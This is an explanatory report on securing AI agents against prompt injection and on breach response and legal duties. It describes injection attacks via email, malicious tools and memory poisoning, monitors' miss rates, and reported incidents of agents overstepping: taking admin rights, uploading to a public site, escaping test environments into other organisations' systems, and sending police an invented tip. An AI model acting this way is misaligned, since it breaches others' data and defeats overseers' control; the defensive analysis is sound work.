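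Correlation between agents' failures can also make the worst case worse. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that falls for it. With 200 exposures and a 1 percent attack success rate, the expected number of breaches is two, whether or not the exposures are independent. If they are independent, the likely outcome is a few isolated breaches. If all 200 agents always react the same way, there is a 99 percent chance of no breaches and a 1 percent chance that all 200 are breached at once. A firm that gives every employee the same assistant is somewhere between these extremes.

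The formula also doesn't hold when an attacker learns from failed attempts, because *p* then rises with each one. Attacks can also transfer between models. In Dziemian and colleagues' study, the attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81 percent of the time against the other models. An attacker who can mislead a robust model may therefore need little extra effort to mislead a weaker one.

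The formula gives the chance of a breach but not its cost, which depends on the agent's permissions.

### What is known about criminal use

Tests measure what happens when someone attacks an agent. They don't measure how often criminals attack, and there is much less public evidence on that. The flaws in Copilot, Deep Research and Rovo have no publicly known victims, and no criminal was behind the attack on Hugging Face.

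Snyk found backdoors in public skill directories, which shows that some people are publishing harmful components for agents to use. Microsoft caught companies trying to plant text in assistants' memories to get better recommendations. That is closer to dishonest marketing than to theft, but a thief could use the same weakness.

The shortage of known victims may mean that criminals still find ordinary phishing and stolen passwords easier, or that victims don't notice the attacks. Thousands of the successful attacks in Gray Swan's competition left no sign in the agent's reply, so a user reading it would have had nothing to report. The record doesn't show which explanation is right, so the shortage is a weak reason to leave an agent with broad access.

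If these attacks became profitable, criminals could start using them quickly, because sending more emails costs almost nothing. If an attacker emailed a million inboxes whose agents each had a 0.1 percent chance of obeying the email, about a thousand agents would obey.

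## Reducing permissions and keeping private data from leaving

Some attacks will get through, so whoever deploys an agent has to limit in advance what it could do if misled. The six agencies' joint guidance, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, takes the same approach. Until security practices and standards mature, it says, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" (quoted by TinyFish). TechInformed lists the guidance's five areas of risk as privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability. Formal standards are at an earlier stage. NIST, the US standards institute, launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February, and National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes its requests for comment on agents' security and identity.

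### Five cuts, in order

The table starts with the measures that work even when no one is paying attention. Approval comes last because it depends on a person reading carefully.

| Step | Harms it limits most | Work it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Remove tools the task doesn't need | Any of the six, depending on the tool | Occasional jobs outside the agent's main task |
| Narrow credentials and make them expire | Personal data theft, modification of sensitive data | Searches across all records, long unattended jobs |
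| Isolate the place where the agent runs | Remote control, process compromise | Work with local files, installed programs or the internal network |
| Restrict exit channels | Personal data theft, context theft, leakage of private model data, remote control | Open web research, mail to new contacts, use of new services |
| Require approval for irreversible acts | Modification of sensitive data, and theft through an exit that has to stay open | Unattended work and fast automatic responses |

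Removing a tool is the most reliable step, since nobody has to write or enforce a rule for a tool the agent doesn't have. The list of tools has to stay short, but some agents can install new ones themselves. McKerchar's *Inside the lethal trifecta*, a guide from the security company Sophos, advises taking that ability away. The agent can still propose a tool, but a person reviews the proposal before it takes effect. Without this review, an attacker who misleads the agent once could give it a permission that lasts into every later session.

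Each credential should cover one kind of operation on one set of records. Agents are poor judges of how narrow a credential can be. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an employee who asked Claude for read-only access to billing data. Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account, but an automated check blocked it. An agent that hands out permissions therefore needs a fixed limit on what it can grant.

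Forgotten copies of a credential, like the token in a stray file at PocketOS, stop working when the credential expires. Suppose an assistant needs ten minutes of access before each of eight client calls. Tokens that expire after ten minutes would work for 80 minutes a day instead of all 1,440. They wouldn't help if a malicious email misled the assistant while a token was valid, so a credential's scope matters more than its lifetime.

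In the strictest arrangement McKerchar describes, the agent picks an operation from a fixed list and fills in the parameters, while a separate program holds the credential, writes the request and sends it to an approved address. The agent can't redirect the request or write its own. Someone has to build a tool for every operation, so McKerchar suggests starting with the three to five most sensitive services.

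According to McKerchar, most agent products include some kind of sandbox but usually leave it off by default. People avoid sandboxes, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, because each new ability needs configuring and any task that requires the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. A sandbox also doesn't stop an agent from misusing the tools and credentials available inside it.

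Where an agent can send data matters as much as which channel it uses. In another case inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. A permission to "upload reports" would have covered both. Anthropic says its automated check now considers whether the destination of a code upload is public, private or trusted. McKerchar notes that a comprehensive list of allowed destinations can take an agent out of the lethal trifecta, but it makes open-ended research impossible, and someone has to update it for each new service.

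### Whether people read approval prompts

The evidence so far suggests that users mostly don't review permission prompts carefully. Claude Code users approve 97 percent of them, and an earlier Anthropic figure was 93 percent. This doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands are safe. But when Claude presents a whole plan for approval, users reject it 39 percent of the time. Some of those rejections are probably about taste rather than safety, but they show that people will push back when a question seems worth reading.

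Anthropic also ran a controlled study with 1,053 paid professional testers, who did coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. At some point in each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

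Auto mode, Anthropic's automated replacement for these prompts, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have stopped 943.

Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify making it the default. The testers had nothing at stake, whereas a developer might read a command more carefully if it would run on the company's live database. Data from real use supports the same conclusion, but it is weaker evidence. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. A model did the grading, and people who choose auto mode may do different work.

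In auto mode, a second model judges each risky action from the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations or the content the tools returned, so neither can persuade it. In tests, an earlier version blocked only 0.4 percent of ordinary actions, but let through 17 percent of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the second model had identified the danger but treated something the user had said as consent. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" as consent to a deletion that the user may not have wanted.

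Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant permission prompts, but points out that 11 percent of the dangerous commands in the study got through. He worries more about prompt injection than about accidents. Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to production systems.

Approval prompts can work if they are rare. McKerchar suggests letting safe, frequent actions through automatically and asking only about rare, irreversible ones, with each approval valid for a single request. A prompt that shows the recipient and the data is also easier to judge than one that shows a line of code. Permanent exceptions undo these safeguards, yet 62 percent of Claude Code's users have either chosen "don't ask again" for commands or used the mode that skips prompts entirely.

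### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control can reduce the number of prompts because the software needs to involve a person only when an action would break a rule. In May 2026, Microsoft added a version called FIDES, which is still experimental, to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) explains how it works in three steps.

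Each piece of content gets two labels. The integrity label is "untrusted" if an outsider could have written or altered the content, and "trusted" otherwise. The confidentiality label is "public", "private" or, for the most sensitive personal data, "user identity".

**Carry the labels along.** Anything the agent produces inherits the strictest labels of the material that went into it. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, write this as

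label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y)

where z comes from x and y, and ⊔ picks the stricter label. Trusted ⊔ untrusted is untrusted, and public ⊔ private is private. A summary of a stranger's web page and a private contract is therefore both untrusted and private.

**The software checks each action before it happens.** Every tool has a rule about what it accepts, and the software compares that rule with the combined labels of everything the model has read so far in the run. If they conflict, the software blocks the action or asks a person.

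Microsoft's example is an agent that sorts bug reports for a public software project. A report from a stranger is untrusted and public. If the agent reads it and then opens a private file, the agent's context becomes untrusted and private. The software then blocks the tool for posting public comments, which accepts only public data, and the tool for changing files, which accepts only trusted data. Both blocks hold even if the report has completely fooled the model. The agent can still summarise and classify the report.

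A confidentiality label can also name the people who may read something. The rule for sending data *d* to a group of recipients *R* is then

allow send(R, d) only if R ⊆ readers(d)

which means that every recipient must be on the list of permitted readers. Suppose Anna and Ben may read a client's record, and Ben and Carla may read the contract. A summary of both can go only to Ben.

Under strict labelling, one email from outside makes the rest of the session untrusted, and the agent can then do little without approval. By default, FIDES avoids this by giving the main model only a reference to untrusted text. A second model with no tools reads the text and returns a summary, which is also labelled untrusted. This requires an extra model call, and the agent has to work from summaries.

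CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, is stricter. One model plans the tool calls using only the user's request, and nothing the tools return can change the plan. This design suits a request like "send this report to Anna" but can't handle "do what the email asks", because the plan would have to depend on the email. FIDES lets the agent open the hidden text in such cases, but then restricts what the agent can do.

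A fixed plan doesn't guarantee that the values in it are right. Ji and colleagues found that an outsider could supply a false value to CaMeL's plan without changing the plan itself, which gave the wrong person access to a house. A rule requiring that value to come from a trusted source would prevent this. It would also stop the agent from taking a guest's ID from a message when the owner wanted it to, unless someone confirmed it.

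Kim, Choi and Lee (2025) address this problem in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* with a system that also has two parts. A trusted agent holds the full credentials and never reads outside text without the user's approval, while an untrusted agent with minimal credentials reads that text. When outside data is about to enter a privileged action, the system alerts the user and shows where the data came from, even if the data contains no instructions. For example, a false bank account number in a genuine-looking invoice would trigger an alert, but the user would still have to notice that the number was wrong.

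### What the rules cost

According to Kolluri and colleagues, who mostly work at Microsoft, rules of this kind have reduced the share of tasks that agents complete in AgentDojo by up to 30 percent. They consider that comparison unfair because the protected agent works alone, while the unprotected one would, in practice, need a person to approve its important actions. So they also counted approvals.

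With OpenAI's older o3-mini model, an agent that asked before every consequential action needed an average of 48.2 approvals over all the tasks it completed. With FIDES, it needed 18.8, and the share of tasks it finished without any approval rose from 24.3 to 50.1 percent. A further version, Prudentia, gives the model the rules so that it can take them into account when planning. With Prudentia, the agent finished 59.1 percent of tasks without approval.

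Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a source instead of approving each action. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user makes one decision instead of ten. But they have to read the email carefully, because that decision covers everything in it.

Prompt Flow Integrity stopped every attack in AgentDojo. Without it, attacks affected 39 to 81 percent of an agent's tasks, depending on the model. In one comparison, the protected agent completed 62 percent of tasks and the unprotected agent completed 81 percent. However, the unprotected agent completed only 12 percent of tasks without also falling for an attack. With protection, tasks took 63 percent longer and used 91 percent more tokens.

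The protected agent raised 1.49 alerts per task, while an agent that asked before every tool call raised 4.11. Kim and colleagues counted an attack as blocked if the user received an alert, since the user might then refuse. Kolluri and colleagues likewise assume that a person would stop harmful actions. Anthropic's testers mostly did not stop them, so both teams' results of zero successful attacks overstate the protection wherever an alert is the last barrier. Fewer alerts may make people more attentive, but neither team tested this with real users.

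The labels can also be wrong. If a developer forgets to label a tool, FIDES treats it as trusted and public, which is the least safe assumption. Microsoft is considering a stricter default. For now, an owner should check that every source in the access inventory has a label.

Correct labels don't stop an agent's own mistakes, such as the deletion at PocketOS. Kolluri and colleagues accept that these rules can replace human approval as a defence against attackers but not against errors. Narrow credentials and backups are still necessary.

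### SEAGENT's zero and the question of trusted tools

Ji and colleagues built a system called SEAGENT, which records how information moves between users, agents, tools and databases and checks each path against a set of rules. One rule blocks an action if unvetted information from outside leads to a tool that could change or run something important. With SEAGENT, 0 percent of attacks succeeded on two benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo. Without protection, 39 percent succeeded on AgentDojo.

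SEAGENT did this with few false alarms, wrongly blocking no tasks that needed one or two tools and 5 percent of those that needed three or more. In ordinary work, its tool calls were correct more often than the unprotected agent's on some tasks and less often on others. On two-tool tasks, for example, 71 percent were correct, compared with 79 percent for the unprotected agent.

Only two false alarms occurred, both when the agent had consulted Wikipedia before trying to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues say that labelling Wikipedia as trusted would solve the problem, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so the label would also remove the protection against a malicious edit. Another of their rules blocks sensitive personal data from reaching the mail tool, which would stop an office assistant from sending a client the client's own record. An owner can write a more precise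 rule, but then the benchmark result no longer applies to the system in use.

More importantly, SEAGENT's result of zero depends on the assumption that the tools come from a trusted supplier. In the MCP Security Bench, the attacker writes the tools. A malicious tool that someone had labelled as trusted could pass SEAGENT's checks, so the zero is little evidence of how SEAGENT would perform on that benchmark. Neither paper tests this. FIDES and Prompt Flow Integrity also assume that the tools are not malicious.

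*ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2026), a design from Northeastern University, drops this assumption. ACE first writes an abstract plan, such as "read a file, then send an email", without looking at the installed tools or their descriptions. It then matches each step to a tool, checks the resulting data flow against the rules, and runs each tool in isolation. A tool with a false description therefore can't add a step to the plan. ACE stopped every attack in two benchmarks and completed more than 80 percent of tasks in a test of ordinary tool use. Owners still need to vet their suppliers, because a falsely described tool receives whatever data its job requires.

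### A detector in front of the tools

Detectors are easier to add than information-flow rules, because nobody has to label the data. One detector, MCIP, is a small language model trained on examples of risky conversations to recognise dangerous tool use. Zhang and colleagues tried it on all ten models in the MCP Security Bench.

| | Attack success rate, before → after | Tasks completed under attack, before → after | Combined score, before → after |
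|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten models | 40.35% → 28.69% | 56.50% → 48.91% | 33.70% → 34.88% |
| Qwen3 8B | 47.23% → 24.04% | 51.15% → 48.34% | 26.99% → 36.71% |
| GPT-5 | 37.17% → 33.35% | 84.33% → 70.11% | 52.99% → 46.73% |

On average, the detector stopped more than a quarter of the attacks that had worked before, but agents also completed about an eighth fewer of their users' tasks. The combined score hardly changed. It rose most for Qwen3 8B, where the detector halved the attack success rate and only slightly reduced task completion. For GPT-5, the best model in the test, the score fell because the detector lowered task completion by 14 percentage points and the attack success rate by less than 4. Two of the Llama models also scored slightly worse.

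Zhang and colleagues note that a malicious tool can look legitimate until it returns its response, so a check made in advance can miss it. Even with the detector, the attack success rate is nearly 29 percent. That is far too high for an agent that handles medical records, so its owner would need other protection.

### Train the model or enforce rules outside it?

Some researchers think the main defence should be training models until they reliably ignore planted instructions. Others expect attackers to stay ahead of that training, so they want software outside the model to limit what the agent can do.

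The best evidence for training comes from a test that Anthropic commissioned from the company Trajectory Labs in July 2026. It covered 72 scenarios, each run ten times, in which a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm such as fraud or data theft. With no extra safeguards, an average of 0.09 percent of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, or about two in 2,160 if that average covers the three models named in the results. No attacks succeeded with auto mode on.

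These results are remarkable, and training achieves them without labels, blocked tasks or extra prompts, but they come from only one developer. Under comparable conditions, with no review of the model's actions, 19 percent of the attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. With OpenAI's own automated reviewer, 5.8 percent succeeded. How well training protects a company therefore depends on which model it chooses.

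The attacks were also prepared against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and didn't adapt to the models in the test. The other side's best evidence comes from attacks that do adapt. Kolluri and colleagues cite research by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attackers got past 12 defences that work by training, prompting or detection. One combination that included special training failed every time. McKerchar concludes from the same research that only adaptive tests count, and that companies should plan as if an attacker already controlled the model.

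Attacks have also failed every time in a test of outside rules. In WASP, a benchmark for agents that use websites, attacks diverted ordinary agents from their tasks in 15 to 61 percent of cases, depending on the model and the site. They never diverted Prudentia, which also needed no approvals. But the users' tasks in WASP were to upvote or comment on a post, which the agent could do without reading the untrusted text. The result also follows from the design. If the rules never allow an important action after the agent has read untrusted text, a test can confirm that the software works but can't show that the rules suit real jobs.

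The disagreement is about which assumption is more likely to fail. Training fails if an attacker finds wording the developer didn't anticipate, while outside rules fail if someone mislabels a source, trusts a deceptive tool or approves an exception out of habit. An owner can inspect labels and rules but not what a model has learned, so outside rules are the better choice for any action that would be unacceptable even once.

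Permission rules can't cover everything, though. An agent that is allowed to read and summarise outside mail can pass on a planted falsehood without breaking any rules, and only a well-trained model or an alert reader will help in that case. A well-trained model also triggers the rules less often, which means fewer permission prompts.

Products have been slow to adopt rules enforced outside the model. Before Microsoft released FIDES, McKerchar found that no mainstream agent had adopted CaMeL or similar designs. Meanwhile, attackers are experimenting with injection. McKerchar cites a Google study of public web pages that found 32 percent more malicious attempts in February 2026 than in November 2025. Most owners will therefore have to start with the simpler cuts to permissions.

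### Cutting down the office assistant

The invented firm's most powerful assistant, version C, could read and send mail, use the web, edit files and run commands, all under an employee's account. Its actual job is to brief staff before client calls. The firm now cuts its permissions in five steps:

1. It removes file editing and the command line. Employees update records themselves.
2. It replaces access to the shared folders with a lookup tool that opens only the records of clients in that day's calendar. Access expires every evening. The assistant can no longer compare clients or prepare for an unexpected call.
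3. It moves the assistant from the laptop into a container, where the assistant can't open files saved on the laptop.
4. It removes web access and outgoing mail, and shows briefings as plain text. The assistant can't look up news about a client or write to one.
5. Staff miss the mail most, so the firm restores it for messages to clients, with an employee approving each one.

The ratings use the same scale as before.

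| Harm | Version C | 1. Fewer tools | 2. Narrow access | 3. Container | 4. No exits | 5. Client mail with approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote control | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Personal data theft | High | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Modification of sensitive data | High | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Process compromise | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |
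| Context theft | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Leakage of private model data | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |

The first step lowers three ratings without affecting the briefings. The second reduces the number of customer records the assistant can reach from 12,000 to about eight, although it can still read one employee's mailbox. The second step also makes the calendar a security control. Outsiders can send invitations, so the lookup tool should count only meetings the employee has accepted.

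The container doesn't change any ratings, because the firm has already removed the command line, which most needed isolating. The container is still worth having in case the assistant's own software has a flaw. If the firm had kept the command line, the container would have been the most important step.

Step 4 reduces every rating to low but takes away the most useful work. A second assistant could do the web research, as long as it has no access to mail or client records and employees don't paste private details into it.

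Step 5 raises three ratings again, because an employee who approves dozens of messages a week will eventually approve a bad one. Information-flow control could lower the rating for personal data theft without removing the assistant's email access. A client's record could go only to the address the firm already has for that client. A message that drew on two clients' records could then go to neither client, so the firm would have to start a new session for each call. The firm would also have to label the emails the assistant reads and whatever the employee types, because FIDES currently treats unlabelled sources as public by default.

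## Detecting, containing and reporting a breach

With reduced permissions, the invented firm's assistant can still read an employee's mailbox and, with the employee's approval, write to clients. If a malicious email gets it to send a client's record to the wrong address, the firm may never notice.

### Why misuse looks like ordinary work

Security software often looks for signs of a break-in, such as an unfamiliar program or a login from another country. A misled agent may show neither, because it uses a valid token, runs on its usual machine and calls its usual tools. The mail server logs a message from a user's account the same way whether the user wrote it, asked the agent to write it, or knew nothing about it.

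An alarm that goes off when an assistant opens unusually many records can catch a large theft. Version B of the assistant could open all 12,000 customer records but needed only about eight a day. If the firm set the alarm at 100 records a day for each assistant, an assistant that stayed just under the limit would take about 120 days to copy the whole list. But if one email misled all 40 employees' assistants and each copied a different part, the theft would take about three days. The firm should therefore also count the total records opened by all its assistants.

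A detector that checks every action can produce far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose each assistant makes 100 tool calls a day and the detector wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. The firm would get 40 false alarms a day, or 10,000 in a working year. With 50 attacks a year and a 1 percent attack success rate, it would have a real breach about once every two years. Whoever checks the alarms would probably soon start dismissing them, much as most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command.

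### The records an investigator needs

In its guidance on agents, Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, warns that knowing a system's input and output is not enough, because an agent also consults its memory and calls tools in between, according to apd.cat's *1 call from an AI agent = 1 new data output* (2026). An investigator also needs a record of those steps.

| Record | What it shows | What it could expose |
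|---|---|---|
| Each tool call, with its inputs and time | What the agent did, and in what order | The text of emails, and passwords in commands |
| Data read | Whose records an attacker could have obtained | Which clients or patients staff were dealing with |
| Destinations | Which addresses, websites and shared files received data | Private contacts |
| Identity used | Which account and token the agent used, on whose behalf, and who approved the action | Who can open what |
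| Requests and changes to memory | Whether anyone asked for the action, and whether its cause is still there | Whatever users have told the agent |

The identity record is most useful if the agent has its own identity, linked to the employee it works for. Otherwise nobody can tell from the log whether the employee or the agent took an action. The agent also shouldn't be able to edit the log. If the agent runs on a supplier's servers, the firm should find out before signing the contract which records it can get and how quickly.

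A complete log is itself worth stealing. If 40 assistants each prepare eight briefings a day, the log gains 80,000 briefings in a working year, and a thief who copied it would have little need for the customer database. Letslaw's *AEPD Guidance on the Use of Agentic AI*, a law firm's summary, says the guidance calls for limiting memory and logs, pseudonymising records (replacing names with codes) and setting retention periods.

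Short retention periods make some investigations harder, since a poisoned memory may have no visible effect for weeks. One compromise is to delete the full text early but keep times, record numbers, identities and destinations for longer. An investigator can work out whom to warn from an entry such as "client 4117, sent to this address", which doesn't repeat the client's details. The entry doesn't show exactly what the message contained, so the firm may have to assume the whole record leaked.

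### Agents inside Indian organisations' systems

In October 2026, India's cyber-security agency, CERT-In, disclosed that AI agents had reached live systems in India without anyone at the affected organisations noticing. Several AI developers had reported the incidents to the agency, saying that their agents had gone beyond their assigned tasks during research and testing.

According to The New Indian Express' *AI agents access confidential data, India's cybersecurity agency issues 'critical' alert* (2026), the agents read business records containing personal data and confidential material. They used credentials and connection settings exposed in public code and application settings, and cloud roles with excessive permissions. A cloud role is a set of permissions that a program or person can take on at a cloud provider.

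The organisations had left this access open, and using it probably looked much like normal activity. Bot Mutiny's *CERT-In Says AI Agents Read Personal Data at Indian Organizations During Testing* (2026) cites TechCrunch's observation that CERT-In described no exploitation of software flaws, unlike at Hugging Face. Each organisation learned of the incident only because the developer reported it, as The Straits Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms’ live systems, government says* (2026) also notes.

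CERT-In didn't name the developers or the organisations, or say whether the agents had changed anything. The number of organisations is also unknown, so the disclosure can't show how common such access is. It does show that an organisation can be affected without deploying an agent, because someone else's agent can use a key the organisation left in public code.

Victims who can't detect an intrusion depend on the developer to find and report it promptly. Bot Mutiny cites a report by The Verge that Google's Gemini model entered three companies' websites during a test in May, and that Google disclosed this only after the Wall Street Journal approached it in September. In another test, an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about a homicide. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

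CERT-In also found a separate campaign in which criminals used freely available AI tools to break into Indian systems for money. The tools cut the time between first access and final damage from days to a few hours, so a company may have little time to respond. The criminals used their own agents, so the campaign is little evidence of how often criminals hijack a company's agent.

### The first notification in Spain

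On 14 September 2026, the AEPD announced the first notification it had received of a personal data breach carried out with an AI agent. Constantin (2026), in *Spain logs its first data breach by an AI agent*, reports that the agent used a well-known language model. It logged in to an organisation's system, then found a flaw in an application. It used the flaw to alter personal data and access invoices.

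The agent belonged to the attacker, so the organisation could not switch it off and had no record of its reasoning. The organisation could only disable the account and examine its own systems' logs. Narrow permissions on that account might not have been enough to contain the breach, because the agent used a flaw in the application after logging in.

Most of the details are unconfirmed. Francisco Pérez Bes, the AEPD's deputy director, said that the information came from the organisation's own notification and needed further analysis (Markovic, 2026, *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent*). The agency named neither the organisation nor the model. The published accounts omit how many people the breach affected, which details the agent changed and how it obtained a working login. Pérez Bes cautioned that the use of a particular model doesn't mean anyone had compromised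 the model or its provider's systems.

One notification is a tiny share of the 4,494 that AEPD (2026) counted in the year to June 2026, including 518 in June, though these figures include updates to earlier notifications. In June, organisations classed 418 as breaches of confidentiality, 108 as breaches of availability and only 20 as breaches of integrity, the category for altered data. Alteration may be that rare, but organisations may also fail to notice it. They may also fail to recognise an agent's involvement, since a log of successful logins doesn't show whether a person or a model made them.

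### What to do, in order

A company that suspects its own agent should respond in this order, with different people working on several steps at once if possible:

1. Stop the agent, including its scheduled jobs and any agents working for it. Pause it without deleting anything, because the session may hold the only copy of the text that misled it.
2. Revoke its credentials. Stopping an agent doesn't cancel a token that someone has copied. Replace every password and key the agent could read, as well as its own, and look for accounts it created.
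3. Check its memory and outputs. A false memory could mislead the agent again as soon as it restarts. Outputs include code, shared documents, calendar entries and requests to other agents, any of which could carry the problem further.
4. Establish what left. Use the logs, since the agent's own explanation may be wrong. If they show only that it opened a folder, assume that it exposed everything in the folder.
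5. Restore data from a copy made before the first bad change, after fixing the weakness that let the attack happen. In the Indian criminal campaign, attackers returned within days to victims who had made only partial repairs, and did more damage.
6. Notify the authorities and the people affected. This step comes last because it depends on the others, but the legal deadline may already be running during the first step.

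The first two steps need to happen within minutes. Pérez Bes warns that procedures designed for manual attacks may be too slow for an agent that tests several systems at once. Someone should therefore have the authority to stop the agent at any hour without calling a meeting. If the office assistant were stopped over a false alarm, employees would miss a morning's briefings. A clinic whose agent books appointments needs a way to book them by hand, or staff may hesitate to stop the agent.

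The firm can practise all six steps with an invented client record. If nobody can work out within a day where the record went, the logs aren't good enough.

### Who has to tell whom

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a personal data breach covers the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, as well as unauthorised disclosure or access. An agent that deletes a clinic's patient list has therefore caused a breach even if nothing leaks. Leaking the model's name isn't a personal data breach, because the name isn't personal data.

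Duties depend on whether a company is a controller or a processor. The controller, usually the company that deploys the agent, decides why and how to process the data. A processor handles data on the controller's behalf, as a model's supplier often does under a business contract. The last row of the table comes from a separate law, the EU's AI Act.

| Who | Must tell | When | In which cases |
|---|---|---|---|
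| Controller | The data protection authority | Without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware | Unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk |
| Controller | The people affected | Without undue delay | If the risk to them is likely to be high, with a few exceptions |
| Processor | The controller | Without undue delay | Every personal data breach |
| Maker of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" | The European Commission's AI Office | Without undue delay | Serious incidents |

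The reporting period starts when the controller becomes aware of the breach, which European regulators interpret as being reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. An organisation like those in India might reach that point only when a developer contacted it months later. Poor logging doesn't excuse the delay, because the GDPR also requires appropriate security, and an authority could ask why the organisation hadn't noticed the breach.

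The GDPR sets a 72-hour deadline only for notifying the authority of a breach. ISMS Forum's guide for Spanish companies, *Guía para la gestión de brechas de datos personales*, presents 72 hours as the limit for the whole response, including containing the breach and telling the people affected, which is a sensible target. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR deadline to 96 hours and requiring notification only for high-risk breaches, so companies should check which version applies.

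A controller can notify before it knows everything about a breach. It can describe the breach, estimate how many people and records it affects, and send the remaining details later. In the AEPD's June figures, 149 of 292 new notifications were initial notifications. A company that decides not to notify must still document the breach and its effects.

### How responsibility divides

If the invented firm's assistant sends client records to a stranger, the firm has to notify the authority, even if the model made the mistake. If the supplier discovers the breach on its side, it has to tell the firm "without undue delay". A contract can replace that phrase with a fixed deadline, which is useful because the two parties may disagree about what it means.

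A company can be a processor for some data and a controller for other data. PocketOS stored bookings for car rental firms, so under EU law it would probably have been their processor and would have had to tell them about the deletion. A model developer that trains on its users' conversations is generally the controller for that training, because it decides to use the data this way.

It is less clear who has to report a breach when a developer's test agent enters another organisation's system. That organisation is still the controller of its own records and may have to report the intrusion once it learns of it. The developer could also become a controller if it keeps copies of personal data. If a criminal uses a commercial model, as may have happened in Spain, the attacked organisation has to report the breach. The model's maker doesn't have to report it just because the criminal used its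 model.

A company that fails to notify can be fined up to €10 million or 2 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. People who suffer damage from a breach of the GDPR can also claim compensation. A processor is liable only if it broke a duty the GDPR places on processors or went outside the controller's lawful instructions. It is unclear how a court would apply this to an agent that uses a permission its deployer gave it to do something nobody requested. A record of what was requested and what the agent was permitted to do would be important evidence for both sides.

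The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives people another route to compensation. It covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026 but excludes the loss of data used for professional purposes, so a company in PocketOS's position couldn't use it to claim for its database. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, points to a defence for manufacturers whose product left their control against their will. He asks whether an AI company should only have to say it didn't want the incident to happen, or whether regulators should examine what it did to prevent it (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

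### The Commission's planned investigations

As of 6 December 2026, the European Commission had not opened formal investigations of OpenAI or Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that investigations could begin in December or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had only requested information and was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its annual sales if it finds that the company broke the AI Act.

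In the summer, OpenAI's agents left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model left its own and entered three other organisations' systems. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that both companies had volunteered documents but the AI Office considered them insufficient. Bloomberg's sources say the Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organisations based in the EU.

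The main legal dispute is over an exemption in the AI Act for research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He called it a stretch to say that an agent's escape during development means the company put it into service. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) also quotes an unnamed Commission official, who agreed that the Commission won't enforce the Act in the testing phase but argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

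The Commission also told Soares that makers of advanced models must assess and reduce serious risks throughout a model's life, starting with its first large training run. On this view, a company could break the law through poor risk assessment while the model was still in the laboratory, even if the model never escaped. Gori calls the AI Act "product legislation", built around placing products on the market. Soares reports that Gori sees no agreement yet on what the AI Office can do about an unreleased model.

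The exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. An accidental escape doesn't fit that definition well, so the exclusion gives the Commission only weak support. Scannell's argument is weaker for models that people outside the company can use. GPT-5.6 Sol played a small part in the Hugging Face attack, and customers were using GPT-5.6 that same month, so its release date could matter.

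A failure to report might be easier to prove than poor containment. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI didn't submit a report the Act required about an incident in May, when its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. OpenAI could still argue that the exemption covers reporting too. Both companies have signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which commits them to report serious incidents and reassess risks afterwards.

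The AI Office can also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company could respond that it had shut down the model and was now using another. He suggested that regulators could instead require safeguards, such as cutting off internet access until the company fixes the problem.

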